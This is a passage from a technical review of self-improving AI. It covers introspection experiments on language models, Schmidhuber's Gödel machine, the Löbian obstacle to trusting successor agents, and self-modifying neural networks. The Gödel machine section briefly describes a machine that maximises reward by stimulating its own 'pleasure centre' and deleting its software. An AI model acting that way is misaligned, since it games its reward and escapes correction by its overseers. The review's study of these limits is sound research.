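Opening files works well for an agent's scaffold, which is ordinary code. The foundation model is harder to read. Suppose a model has 100 billion weights and can take in a million tokens, or word pieces, at a time. Even at one token per weight, reading all the weights would fill its input 100,000 times. The weights would also be very hard to interpret, because a single weight, unlike many lines of code, hardly ever shows what it does. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang add that no established evidence shows that deployed models can access and control their own weights.

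Their more theoretical argument is weaker. They say that a model can describe its weights only approximately, because weights are numbers and not symbols, and that the errors would build up with each round of self-editing. This could be a problem for a network that had to represent all its weights in its internal activity. But a computer stores each weight as a fixed string of bits and can copy it exactly. The weights and the code that runs them make up a finite program, so Kleene's theorem applies to them too.

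Like von Neumann's copier, an agent could copy a weight file without understanding it. It could also retrain the model, but this would give it only indirect control over the weights. Choosing a useful direct change to the weights is difficult because the agent needs some idea of what the change would do.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang describe another obstacle. A standard language model does only a limited amount of step-by-step computation before producing each token, too little to simulate itself. Writing out a chain of reasoning allows more steps, because each new token becomes part of the next input. But the model is then reasoning about words it has written rather than running the operations of its own weights.

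### What language models can tell about themselves

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang call the self-knowledge of current models "quasi-introspection". In their assessment, models have a partial picture of their own abilities, predict their own behaviour poorly and detect their own errors unreliably. The changes models make to themselves are also shallow and soon stop helping. One of the better positive findings in their review comes from Ferrando and colleagues, who in 2025 found patterns inside a model that separate names it recognises from names it doesn't. Altering these patterns changed how often the model made things up, so the patterns are involved in producing its answers.

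Much of the debate is about whether a model has privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outsider observing its behaviour would lack. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, since people don't need to watch themselves eat to know that they are hungry.

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes three earlier experiments. Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and it did so better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. Song and colleagues asked models which sentences were grammatical and compared their answers with the probabilities that models assign to those sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. Jack Lindsey added a pattern, such as the one for writing in capital letters, to a model's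 internal activity and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. In some trials, the model named the added idea.

The results from 2026 also conflict. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) introduces tests meant to separate real self-modelling from guesses that an outsider could make. Leading models showed privileged access to their own policies (how they tend to respond), but doing well on one task didn't reliably carry over to another. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) notes that the failures Song and colleagues found were in smaller models, so they may be weak evidence about the strongest ones.

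*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined two kinds of test that had seemed to show introspection. In one, models predict labels calculated from their own internal states. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did just as well, so the models may not have used their internal states. In the other, models try to detect tampering with those states, as in Lindsey's experiment. The models couldn't reliably tell tampering apart from changes to the input, which suggests that they noticed something odd without knowing where it came from.

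A model's reports of its own temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choices are, have a similar weakness. *In-Context Neurofeedback* found that a model told to write a "crazy" sentence usually reported a high temperature, whatever the real setting was. Anyone reading the sentence could have made the same guess. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also cites a finding that models predict their own temperature no better than they predict other models'.

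The survey calls the overall evidence mixed. There is fairly good evidence that some models can predict their own behaviour better than an outside model can, but much weaker evidence that they can observe the internal states behind that behaviour.

For self-improvement, predicting behaviour may be the less important ability, because an agent can usually run a copy of itself and see what it does. Apart from the randomness in its word choices, this is as accurate as any prediction could be. But running an unmodified copy doesn't show the agent how it would behave after an edit to its weights. To learn that, it has to edit a copy and test the result, as a human engineer would, or understand its internal workings well enough to predict the effect.

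## Rewriting only after a proof: the Gödel machine

An agent that edits a copy of itself and tests the copy learns only how the edit performed in that test, and the result may not carry over to everything it does later. Some changes can't be tested this way at all, because their effects take a lifetime to appear. Schmidhuber points out that a machine that tested one such change to the end would have no time left to use the result.

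Schmidhuber's Gödel machine can rewrite any of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite will bring more reward than leaving the code alone. It is named after Kurt Gödel, the logician who showed in 1931 that formal statements can refer to themselves.

### The parts of the machine

The Gödel machine is an ordinary computer that runs once, in steps t = 1, 2, ..., T. Its state, s, is the entire contents of its memory as a string of bits. At each step, a fixed hardware rule computes the machine's next state from its current state and the state of the environment, Env. Software can't alter that rule, the clock or the incoming data, but it can change everything else.

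The initial software, p(1), has two parts that run side by side. The initial solver, e(1), is the task agent, which interacts with the environment and earns reward. It can be any existing learning algorithm, even a poor one. The proof searcher is the improver, which produces pairs of a candidate program, called switchprog, and a proof about it. If switchprog runs, it can overwrite the solver, the searcher or both.

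To prove anything about its future, the machine needs premises. The initial software contains these axioms:

- **Hardware:** how each instruction changes the state from one step to the next.
- **Rewards:** which inputs count as reward or punishment, and what each instruction and action costs.
- **Environment:** what the designer knows about how the environment responds. This can be a complete description or just a set of probability distributions that might be correct.
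- **Initial code:** the text of p(1) itself. The quine method from the previous section makes this possible without circularity.
- **Utility:** the formula for the machine's overall goal.
- **General mathematics:** the usual axioms of arithmetic, probability and the handling of text.

The searcher runs short programs, called proof techniques, instead of going through all possible proofs in order. These programs build proofs with six instructions. One instruction adds an axiom to the proof, and another applies a rule of inference to two earlier lines. Since no instruction can add an invalid line, a finished proof needs no separate verification. A third instruction adds the contents of part of the machine's memory, with the time, as a theorem, so the machine can use its observations in a proof. The other three delete a line, set switchprog, and check whether the last line is the theorem the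 machine needs.

### The goal and the target theorem

Schmidhuber's standard formula for utility is

u(s, Env) = E_μ [ r(time) + r(time + 1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ].

Here r(τ) is the reward at step τ, and "time" is the current step. E_μ is the expected value under μ, a probability distribution for how the environment behaves, and the bar means "given the current state of the machine and its surroundings". So u is the expected total reward from now until the end of the machine's life. A longer life can bring more reward, so actions that extend it can raise u. The designer can choose a different formula, such as one for the worst case.

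A proof must end with a target theorem of this form:

u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 1), Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 0), Env(t₁)].

The switchbit is a single bit in memory. When it is 1, the machine runs switchprog, and when it is 0, the machine carries on as before. The symbol ⊕ means "the same state, but with this bit set as shown". The theorem compares the futures that follow from two states at step t₁ that differ only in this bit. The step is specified because finding and checking a proof takes time, and a rewrite that would have been useful an hour ago may not be useful now.

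### One rewrite, step by step

Suppose a Gödel machine sorts mail for a billion steps. A letter arrives every 1,000 steps, whatever the machine does, and each sorted letter earns one point. The initial solver takes 1,600 steps per letter, mainly because it looks up each sender by reading an address list from the top. It misses any letter that arrives while it is busy, so it sorts only every second letter.

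A proof technique now writes a switchprog that alphabetizes the list and installs a faster lookup. Each letter will then take 600 steps, so the solver will keep up. The switchprog also deletes the proof searcher, which will have nothing useful left to find. The installation takes 20,000 steps, during which the solver will miss about 20 letters.

The technique sets t₁ at step 200 million. That leaves 800 million steps, in which 800,000 letters will arrive.

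1. If the machine switches, it will sort all but about 20 of them and earn about 799,980 points.
2. If the machine doesn't switch and nothing else changes, it will earn 400,000 points. But the proof can't use this figure, because the searcher would still be running and might find the same rewrite again, or a better one. The technique needs an upper limit on what the unchanged machine could earn.
3. No program can sort a letter before it arrives, so the limit is at most 800,000. From the axioms about its own code, the technique also proves that the searcher would need at least 200,000 steps to build another suitable proof. The old solver would lose about 100 letters in that time, which lowers the limit to about 799,900.
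4. Since 799,980 is more than 799,900, the target theorem follows.

The technique finishes at step 199,990,000 and runs the check. This is before t₁, so the check sets the switchbit to 1, waits until step 200 million has passed, and hands control to switchprog. If the proof had come too late, the machine would have needed a new proof with a later t₁.

### Why the rewrite is globally optimal

Many improvement methods accept any change that helps, so they can get stuck with a small gain that rules out a larger one. Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem is meant to exclude this. Given a formal utility function and consistent axioms, running a switchprog that has passed the check has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find another.

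The proof works because the right-hand side of the target theorem, the value of not switching, already includes the reward from any later rewrite the searcher might find. If the searcher would soon find a much better rewrite, the unchanged machine would run it and collect the extra reward. The right-hand side would then be larger and the target theorem false, so the machine could not prove it from true axioms. The proof is easy because the target theorem nearly contains the conclusion, but proving a target theorem in the first place is hard.

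Schmidhuber says that this same comparison collapses all higher levels of improvement into one. A rewrite might help the solver but damage the searcher, or help the searcher but damage its ability to improve itself later. Any such damage would reduce later rewards, which u already includes up to step T. The machine therefore needs no second improver to judge the first, and no third to judge the second. It also avoids a problem with Gödel Agent, whose fixed score applied only to how the agent did its task, because in a Gödel machine the value of a better improver is exactly the extra reward it will eventually bring.

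### What the optimality depends on

A rewrite is "globally optimal" here only relative to what this particular searcher would find if it kept going. A mediocre rewrite can therefore be optimal if a brilliant one would take too long to find. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever find a rewrite.

The axioms also have to be true. Schmidhuber assumes only that they are consistent, meaning they don't lead to a contradiction, but consistent axioms can still be false. If the mail actually came twice as fast on Mondays, the machine could correctly derive a false target theorem and make a harmful change.

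Optimality also depends on the utility function. Schmidhuber describes a task in which the machine gets the most reward by activating its own pleasure centre forever, as quickly as possible. It might then delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, and this rewrite would be optimal under the theorem.

Higher utility doesn't mean that the machine can solve new kinds of problems, either. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) distinguishes a proof that a rewrite raises utility from a proof that an agent can decide questions beyond its available resources. The mail sorter's rewrite raises its score, but the old code could have answered any question the new code can, only more slowly.

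In 2026 Zhang, Yuan and Zhang proved that their introspective programs, which reconstruct, simulate and edit their own source, are equivalent to the Gödel machine under a notion they call rewrite equivalence. The global optimality guarantee then carries over, but only if the evaluator establishes what the target theorem would. It therefore can't cover programs whose evaluator accepts every change, and it is still subject to all the conditions above.

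### Improvements that have no proof

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows that any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic, and whose axioms a program can list, has true statements that can't be proved within it. The machine may therefore ignore some useful rewrites because it can't prove that they are useful. Schmidhuber accepts this and replies that humans can't do much without a proof either.

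That reply overlooks that people often adopt changes because they worked in a trial. The machine can do something similar. It can record the trial's results as theorems and use the probability axioms to prove that the change has a higher expected reward given those results, without proving that it will certainly work. The weight given to the trial still depends on the probabilities the designer put into the axioms.

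In 1967, Manuel Blum published his speed-up theorem, which shows that some problems have no fastest program. For any chosen degree of speed-up, there is a problem for which every program can be replaced by another that is faster by that degree on all but finitely many inputs. Blum later showed that no general procedure can find these faster programs. A Gödel machine working on such a problem could therefore miss an endless series of improvements.

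Schmidhuber again answers that the machine ignores what it can't prove but can still use any speed-up it can prove, in any part of its software. His reply about Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can decide in general what other programs compute, seems stronger. He says such results concern infinitely many inputs, while a machine with a limited life receives only a limited number. A Blum-style rival might therefore be no faster on any input the machine ever receives.

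### The cost of finding a proof

Provable improvements may still take too long to find. Schmidhuber's initial searcher divides its time among proof techniques much as Levin's search does among programs. Suppose the shortest suitable technique has 50 instructions, each one of 70 equally likely kinds. Its share of the time is about 1 in 10⁹², so the searcher would take far too long to reach it, even if it ran in a single step.

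Unlike Levin's and Hutter's methods, the Gödel machine can replace its slow searcher with a better one. But it has to prove that the replacement is worthwhile, and the slow searcher has to find that first proof. Schmidhuber's main suggestion is to give the machine useful theorems as extra axioms, though he doesn't specify which ones.

Some target theorems have short proofs. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the initial solver is a time-limited version of AIXI that has a very long set-up phase before it acts. If the axioms show that pressing a lever brings the maximum reward, the machine can easily prove that it should stop the set-up and press the lever.

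Small rewrites can also be easier to justify than complete ones. Schmidhuber imagines an agent with an empty fridge at 8 p.m., half an hour before the shops close. It can prove that it should leave now and work out the details of the route on the way. For this case he uses a weaker target theorem, with ≥ in place of >, which lets the machine make any change it can prove does no harm.

The computation needed to search for proofs is a less serious objection today than when Schmidhuber wrote, because automated theorem provers are much better now. The design works with any initial searcher, so a modern prover could replace the original one. But a better prover doesn't supply true axioms about the environment, and for a robot or an agent on the internet, these may be harder to get than the proofs.

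### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

The mail sorter's proof was easy partly because the rewrite deleted the searcher. If the searcher had stayed, the machine would also have had to prove that its later rewrites wouldn't make things worse. The natural argument is that the later machine will rewrite itself only if it has a proof that the rewrite helps, and whatever it proves is true, so the rewrite will help.

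The trouble is the claim that whatever it proves is true. Let T be a formal theory strong enough to reason about its own proofs (from here on, T is a theory and not the machine's last step). Write □φ for "T proves φ", where φ is any statement. Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, is then:

If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

It follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which a consistent theory of this kind can't prove its own consistency:

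1. Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true".
2. Add the assumption that φ is false, and call the larger theory T*. Now T* proves that T doesn't prove φ.
3. If T doesn't prove φ, then adding "φ is false" to T causes no contradiction. So T* proves that T* is consistent.
4. By Gödel's theorem, T* must be inconsistent.
5. Assuming that φ is false therefore leads to a contradiction in T, so T proves φ.

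A theory can thus prove "if φ is provable, then φ is true" only if it can already prove φ. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) says that self-trust is impossible for a proof system "except when it already knows the answer". For a Gödel machine, φ might be "the rewrite I will make at step 300 million is an improvement". The machine can't approve that rewrite in advance on the grounds that its future self will have a proof.

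Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this difficulty the Löbian obstacle in 2013. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, analysed it for a machine much like Schmidhuber's. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. In their model, an untrusted suggester proposes an action with a proof that it is at least as good as a default action, and a verifier checks the proof. If the proof fails, the agent takes the default.

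Such an agent can't justify even a minor rewrite that leaves it with the same kind of suggester, verifier and theory. Simply adding an axiom of self-trust makes things worse, because by Löb's theorem the agent could then prove that every possible action, including terrible ones, is at least as good as the default.

Schmidhuber suggests that the machine could easily prove the value of making part of its proof searcher twice as fast, but the obstacle affects this example too. A faster searcher makes later rewrites happen sooner, which is good only if those rewrites are improvements. The machine would need some other way to show that they are.

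Fallenstein and Soares also find a problem on the other side of the target theorem, which is that the machine can't rule out that its own theory is inconsistent. An inconsistent machine could "prove" anything, and by luck it might approve the best possible plan. They conclude that the machine can't prove any action strictly better than staying the same. That seems too strong, because the mail sorter is a counterexample. No plan can sort letters that haven't arrived, and no proof, sound or not, can be ready within 200,000 steps. But few real tasks have such a convenient upper limit.

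Too much self-trust also causes trouble, even without formal proofs. Suppose an agent wants somebody to press a button at some point and doesn't care when. It decides it can wait, because its next version will either press the button or have good grounds for thinking that a later version will. Every later version reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. An agent that can't trust its successor has to press the button now, so the Löbian obstacle prevents this mistake. Any solution to the obstacle has to avoid bringing the paradox back.

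### Proposed ways round the obstacle

Each version could use a weaker theory than the one before. A theory T₇ can include an axiom that T₆ is trustworthy, T₆ can include the same axiom about T₅, and so on down to T₀, which might be standard set theory. The agent can then justify seven rewrites before it runs out of theories. Fallenstein and Soares find this unsatisfactory, and it seems to defeat the purpose of self-improvement.

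They find another result more promising. Fallenstein had constructed an infinite sequence of sound theories, each able to prove that the next theory's theorems are true when they have the form "at every future time, such-and-such holds" and a program can check the claim for any given time. An example of such a claim is "the AI has not destroyed the world by time t". If the agent gives later rewards steadily less weight, and everything involved is computable, it can put its target theorem in this form and justify rewrites indefinitely. This seems to come closest to the original design, but it places conditions on the utility function and the environment.

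A more cautious approach limits what the machine can change. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests that a successor could be allowed to think but not act, which would make it a theorem-proving assistant. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean preventing it from changing some of its source code. The machine would be easier to trust, but it would no longer be fully self-referential.

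The logic could also change. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) traces Löb's theorem to three common assumptions about knowledge and belief, combined with sentences that refer to themselves. One assumption is that an agent that knows something also knows that it knows it. Most standard models of rational agents use logics that become inconsistent in this setting. The paper offers two replacements that avoid the obstacle while keeping a plausible account of belief. They are foundations for describing an agent, but a Gödel machine would still need a way to prove target theorems with them.

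Other proposals use degrees of confidence instead of proof, but this doesn't automatically help. Fallenstein and Soares report that a probabilistic system by Paul Christiano and colleagues, designed to avoid the obstacle, ran into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* suggests that a "heuristic estimator", which revises its estimates as it sees new arguments, might be able to trust itself, but nobody had a clear enough picture of how such an estimator would work to test this.

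Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, is a worked-out algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes. The probabilities behave like market prices in that no efficiently computable betting strategy can make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited amount. The algorithm also has a form of self-trust. Roughly, if it learns that it will later assign a statement a high probability, it assigns the statement a high probability now. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the algorithm never treats its conclusions as certain.

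These guarantees hold only in the long run, though, and an agent about to rewrite itself may need to be right the first time. Trusting one's later beliefs also differs from trusting a successor's actions. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* page of posts on the subject lists one called "Logical Inductor Tiling and Why it's Hard".

"Tiling" here means that a property of an agent persists because the agent chooses successors that share it. Demski's *Understanding Trust* gives basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility, using several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that would have looked best before it made its observations. One result assumes that the agent knows exactly which action its future self will find best. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* drops this assumption and shows that the agent's error carries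 over to the conclusion without growing. An agent that misjudges its future choices by a small amount may therefore prefer a self-modification by up to that amount. The problem disappears only if learning reduces the error to zero for every modification the agent might consider.

### Attempts to build one

Bas Steunebrink, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group, worked on an implementation and described its progress in MIRI's interview *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013). He had built Sleight, a programming system in which running code could inspect and change its own instructions, its variables and its list of unfinished function calls. Sleight divided its work into tiny blocks and allowed an interruption between any two, so on an ordinary desktop computer a program had about 50 million chances per second to examine itself. A program could easily cripple itself, but it couldn't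 crash the virtual machine that ran it, because it couldn't edit that machine.

Steunebrink considered the problem of self-access solved, but the system couldn't yet prove things about itself. He was still describing the exact effect of each Sleight instruction in a form that a program running on Sleight could reason about. These descriptions are the hardware axioms in Schmidhuber's design. He mentioned Löb's theorem as a possible hurdle. Another was that automated provers are normally built to reason about something that doesn't change, while this prover would be part of the running program it was analysing.

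He also doubted that anyone could start a Gödel machine and just wait for it to improve. He expected such systems to need repeated tests and corrections, like children at school. He was working on a different kind of self-growing system at the same time.

Practical work has since moved away from proof. In their 2026 review, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang report that working systems generally rely on statistical approximations and benchmark results instead. They call the Gödel machine's verification guarantees "uncomputable", which is slightly misleading because a computer can easily check a finished proof, but no procedure can always tell whether a proof exists.

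*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin et al., 2025) still requires a certificate for each rewrite, but accepts statistical evidence in place of a proof. The system generates candidates in one stage and confirms them in another. This matters because the best of a hundred useless changes will often look good by chance on the data used to choose it. The system also limits the total risk of accepting a bad change over the whole series of rewrites. For example, it could keep that risk to 5% by allowing 2.5% for the first test, 1.25% for the second, and so on.

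Wu and colleagues tested this in controlled numerical and synthetic experiments and found a trade-off among accepting bad changes, missing good ones and doing more verification. Their certificate also applies to a specified evaluation objective, which, like Gödel Agent's score, may not measure how well a version improves itself.

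## Neural networks that change all their own weights

The Gödel machine rewrites program code, and most small random changes to code break it. In a neural network, by contrast, a slight change to one weight usually changes the network's behaviour only slightly, so a training algorithm can work out which way to move each weight without proving anything. If a network had access to its own weights while it ran, it could change them in many small steps, including the weights that control the changes.

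### A network that can address its own weights

Schmidhuber worked out in 1993 how a network could do this. Every connection gets a binary address, much like a location in a computer's memory. With 1,024 connections, ten units are enough to spell out any address. The network has some special units for using these addresses:

- Error inputs show the network how far its last outputs were from the correct ones.
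- Analysing outputs spell out the address of a weight to read, and a special input then receives the value of that weight.
- Modifying outputs spell out the address of a weight to change, and one further output, Δ, gives the size of the change.

Each weight w then follows the rule

w(t + 1) = w(t) + Δ(t) · g(‖adr(w) − mod(t)‖²).

Here adr(w) is the weight's address, mod(t) is the address given by the modifying outputs, and ‖…‖² is the squared distance between the two. The function g is 1 when the distance is zero and close to 0 otherwise, so in effect only the addressed weight changes. Because g is smooth, a training algorithm can still calculate how each starting weight affects the final error.

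The outputs that modify the network's weights depend on weights that also have addresses. The network can therefore change how it modifies its weights, and also change how it makes that kind of change.

Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts the starting weights from outside the network. After each training sequence, it moves every starting weight in the direction that reduces the error. This takes a lot of memory and computation, because the algorithm has to track how each of the n starting weights influences each of the n current ones. Storage grows as n² and the time per step as n² log n (the paper's abstract gives n log n, but its derivation leads to the larger figure). A network with a million connections would need about a trillion stored numbers. Schmidhuber also warned that training could get stuck in many places, and he reported no experiments.

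### One update by hand

A network that changes its weights one at a time takes a long time to change many of them. *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself* (Irie, Schlag and colleagues, 2022) describes a network that updates a whole weight matrix in one step.

A weight matrix is a table of weights that turns a list of inputs into a list of outputs, one for each row. To get an output, the network multiplies each input by the matching weight in that row and adds up the results. In the self-referential matrix, some rows produce the layer's ordinary output, y. The other rows produce three instructions for changing the matrix:

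- The key, k, is the pattern whose response the update will change.
- The query, q, is the pattern that supplies the new response.
- The learning rate, β, determines how far the old response moves towards the new one.

For an input x at step t, the equations are

y, k, q, β = Wₜ₋₁ φ(x)

v̄ = Wₜ₋₁ φ(k)

v = Wₜ₋₁ φ(q)

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ + σ(β) · (v − v̄) ⊗ φ(k).

The function φ turns a list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to one, giving larger numbers larger shares. The function σ maps β to a number between 0 and 1. The vector v̄ is the matrix's current response to the key, and v is its response to the query. The operation ⊗ multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other, producing a table the same shape as W.

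With two inputs and one ordinary output, W has six rows: one for y, two for k, two for q and one for β. Suppose the two rows that produce the key are

```
3  1
0  2
```

1. An input arrives with φ(x) = (0.25, 0.75). The key is (3 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.75, 0 × 0.25 + 2 × 0.75) = (1.5, 1.5). Its two numbers are equal, so φ(k) = (0.5, 0.5).
2. Suppose the other rows give φ(q) = (0.75, 0.25) and σ(β) = 0.4.
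3. These two rows respond to the key with v̄ = (2, 1) and to the query with v = (2.5, 0.5). The difference is (0.5, −0.5).
4. Multiplying the difference by φ(k) gives 0.25 for both weights in the top row and −0.25 for both in the bottom row. The learning rate reduces these to 0.1 and −0.1.

The new rows are

```
 3.1  1.1
−0.1  1.9
```

If the same input arrives again, the key will be (1.6, 1.4) instead of (1.5, 1.5), so the next update will change how the matrix responds to a slightly different pattern. The remaining four rows, including those that produce the query and the learning rate, change by the same rule in the same step. In practice, Irie and colleagues use four learning rates, one for each of the parts of the matrix that produce y, k, q and β.

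This design also addresses the regress of improvers. In earlier work, a "slow" network with fixed weights rewrote the weights of a "fast" one. Adding a third network to rewrite the slow one only moved the fixed weights up a level, so Irie and colleagues put all the levels into a single matrix.

### Why the network has to reuse its numbers

All four weights in the example changed by the same amount, up or down, because the network has too few outputs to set each weight separately. A layer with N inputs and N outputs has N² weights, so a layer with 1,000 of each has a million weights but only 1,000 outputs. Adding outputs doesn't help, because each new output adds another 1,000 weights.

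The network therefore has to use the same numbers several times, which Kirsch and Schmidhuber call variable sharing. They show that any connected network that updates all of its variables must do this. Such a network computes as many new values as it has old ones, so it could avoid sharing only if each new value depended on a single old one. If any new value combines two old ones, some old value has to be used twice.

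Irie's method multiplies each number in one list by each number in another, so two lists of 1,000 numbers can determine a million weight changes. But every row of weights changes in the same pattern, scaled up or down, so the network can't adjust one weight independently of the others. Schmidhuber's 1993 network could adjust weights individually because it reused the same few address units for one weight after another, but it was much slower.

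Under Irie's equations, a row whose weights are all equal never changes. The elements of φ always sum to one, so the row produces the same number for every key and query, and the difference between its two outputs is always zero. A matrix that starts as all zeros therefore stays that way. The update rule covers every weight, but the values the weights can reach depend on their starting values.

### Starting weights from outside training

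In Irie's design, gradient descent trains only the starting matrix, W₀. *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (2023), which builds on the design, describes W₀ as encoding "the seed self-modification algorithm". In the game experiments, the matrix changes at every step and returns to W₀ at the end of each episode, so anything it has learned about changing itself is lost. Only the outside training carries over to the next episode. As long as an outside algorithm sets the starting values, a fixed-weight network with enough memory can represent all the same behaviour, as an earlier section explained.

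Irie and colleagues compared their matrix with DeltaNet, which has a slow network with fixed weights and a fast one with changing weights. The comparison shows roughly what a network gains by changing all its weights instead of only some.

The self-referential matrix and DeltaNet both classified 47.0% of photographs from five unfamiliar classes correctly after one example per class. After five examples per class, DeltaNet was slightly ahead, with 62.7% against 61.4%. When a stream of handwritten characters switched to photographs without warning, the self-referential matrix classified 53.3% of the photographs correctly, against 50.4% for DeltaNet.

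The researchers also trained the self-referential matrix and DeltaNet on six video games at once and tested them on unseen levels. The matrix scored 20.0 and DeltaNet 18.6, with standard deviations of 1.8 and 1.7, so the gap may be chance. A version of the matrix that couldn't change itself scored 15.3. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from having some weights that change during play. When the researchers erased the matrix's changes after every 50 steps, it scored 16.1, so the changes need time to build up.

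None of these tasks measures whether the network gets better at improving itself, as Irie and colleagues acknowledge. They add that nothing guarantees a network's changes will keep serving the objective it was trained on.

### Keeping the changes that pay

Other methods let a network find its own weights and only filter the results. The success-story algorithm, which Schmidhuber and two colleagues published in 1997, saves regular checkpoints and undoes a network's changes to itself when its average reward falls. Ren and colleagues describe the aim as making reward speed up over the long term. For example, an agent might earn 2 points an hour until noon and then change itself. The algorithm restores the weights from noon if the agent then earns 1.5 points an hour, but keeps the change if it earns 3.

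This can reward a better improver, because a change that only affects later changes still gets credit for the reward they bring. But if the task happens to get easier just after a harmful change, the algorithm will probably keep that change. Kirsch and Schmidhuber also point out that the algorithm follows a single line of versions, which slows exploration.

Their own method, fitness monotonic execution, keeps many versions and gives more running time to the better ones:

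1. It starts with one network with random weights.
2. It picks a stored version to run, choosing those with higher average reward much more often.
3. That version interacts with its task for 1,000 steps and changes its own weights as it goes.
4. The changed version joins the collection, and the cycle repeats.

No outside algorithm adjusts the weights, so any weight that the network couldn't change would keep its random starting value. This method therefore needs a self-referential network, or at least one that can work despite a few random weights. The versions differ because of randomness in the task and in the network's choice of actions.

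Kirsch and Schmidhuber tested the method on small tasks, using a network with three layers of 32 units. One task was a two-armed bandit, a choice between two levers that give rewards of 1 and 0. After about 40 self-modifications, the method found a version of the network that always chose the lever with the reward of 1. Hill climbing, which adds random noise to the weights and keeps the best result, did just as well. In a harder version of the task, the levers swapped places at random times. Only a network that received its reward as an input learned to switch levers.

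In Cartpole, the network has to balance a pole on a moving cart. The best versions lasted about 100 steps, a modest result given that the standard task runs for 200 or 500. Over five runs, the method learned faster than hill climbing. Kirsch and Schmidhuber take this as a sign that the method selects better ways of self-modifying as well as better policies. That is plausible, but the network's changes also have a different structure from random noise, so they might suit Cartpole better from the start, even if they never improve. A fairer comparison would use changes with the same structure, made by a network whose way of changing itself can't evolve.

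### Selection is also a fixed procedure

One objection to fitness monotonic execution is that its selection rule is itself an optimiser designed by people. Kirsch and Schmidhuber do not settle whether the rule counts as an optimiser, but they say that an optimiser usually determines how a solution changes, whereas here the networks generate their own changes.

The selection rule still matters a lot. Lu and colleagues simulated evolution in which each individual has a list of numbers. The first number is its fitness, and each later number raises the one before it. The numbers further along the list bring no benefit if only the best individual survives each generation.

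Their proof shows that when only one individual survives, the whole next generation descends from it before a better number two or more places below fitness has had time to affect which individual is chosen. If at least two individuals survive, their lines can compete for enough generations for the better number to raise fitness, so selection favours improvement at every level.

Fitness monotonic execution has a variant that always runs the current best version. By analogy with the simulation, that variant might stop favouring better improvers. The analogy is loose, since networks are far more complicated than lists of numbers, but it supports the objection. Kirsch and Schmidhuber removed the outside learning algorithm, but a person still has to choose a selection rule that gives better improvers enough time for their advantage to show.

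### Self-modifying layers since 2025

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) applied self-modification to language models with up to 1.3 billion weights. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, trained matrices turn each token into a key, a value and a query, and they stay fixed while the model reads. Its design, Hope, replaces most of these matrices with small networks, called memories, that change as the model reads. One memory stores content, and others produce the keys, the values, the learning rate η and the retention rate α, which determines how much of the old memory to keep.

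Each memory also produces its own training target. When the memory is a plain matrix M, the update is

Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ (αI − η k kᵀ) − η (Mₜ₋₁ k − v̂) kᵀ, where v̂ = Mₜ₋₁ v.

Here, I is the matrix that leaves any list unchanged, and k kᵀ is the key multiplied by itself using the ⊗ operation above. The first part weakens the old memory, especially what it stores for the current key. The second part moves the memory's response to that key towards the target v̂.

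Hope can't change this update rule, which Behrouz and colleagues call delta gradient descent with weight decay. The measure of error and the matrix that produces queries also stay fixed, and an outside training process sets the starting memories. To save time, Hope processes text in chunks and calculates all the keys, values and rates for a chunk from the memories as they were before that chunk. A change to how the model learns therefore has no effect until the next chunk.

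At 1.3 billion weights, Hope averaged 58.0% on a set of language and common-sense tests, compared with 56.8% for Titans, an earlier design with a changing memory, and 53.4% for a transformer. Part of this gain comes from another addition, a chain of ordinary layers that update at different speeds. Removing that chain lowered accuracy on the reasoning tests from 58.1% to 57.3%. Accuracy fell further, to 55.1%, without the inner step that produces values, so self-modification seems to help at this scale.

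Other results in the paper are weaker evidence for this. Hope solved every test of recognising patterns in strings, such as whether the number of ones is even, while a transformer failed several. But an LSTM, an older network whose weights stay fixed as it reads, also solved them all, so success on these tests probably depends on carrying information forward from step to step. The main tests of learning new material over time used a variant of Hope that had ordinary attention in place of the self-modifying memories.

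Self-modification can also be unstable. In *VisionHOPE*, a version of Hope for images (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the memories determine the size of their own next update, so a large update can lead to an even larger one. Without a limit on the step size, the calculations broke down early in training.

Peng and colleagues added a rule that allows only small steps when a key and its value differ greatly, and a second limit that rarely had any effect. They prove that the memories then never grow in overall size as the network scans an image. With these limits, a mid-sized model classified 82.3% of test images correctly. It classified 81.7% correctly when only the content memory could change, so the ability to change how it learns added 0.6 percentage points. The update rule, the limits and the query matrix stay fixed, and the memories return to their trained starting values for every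 new image.

### Language models that write their own training data

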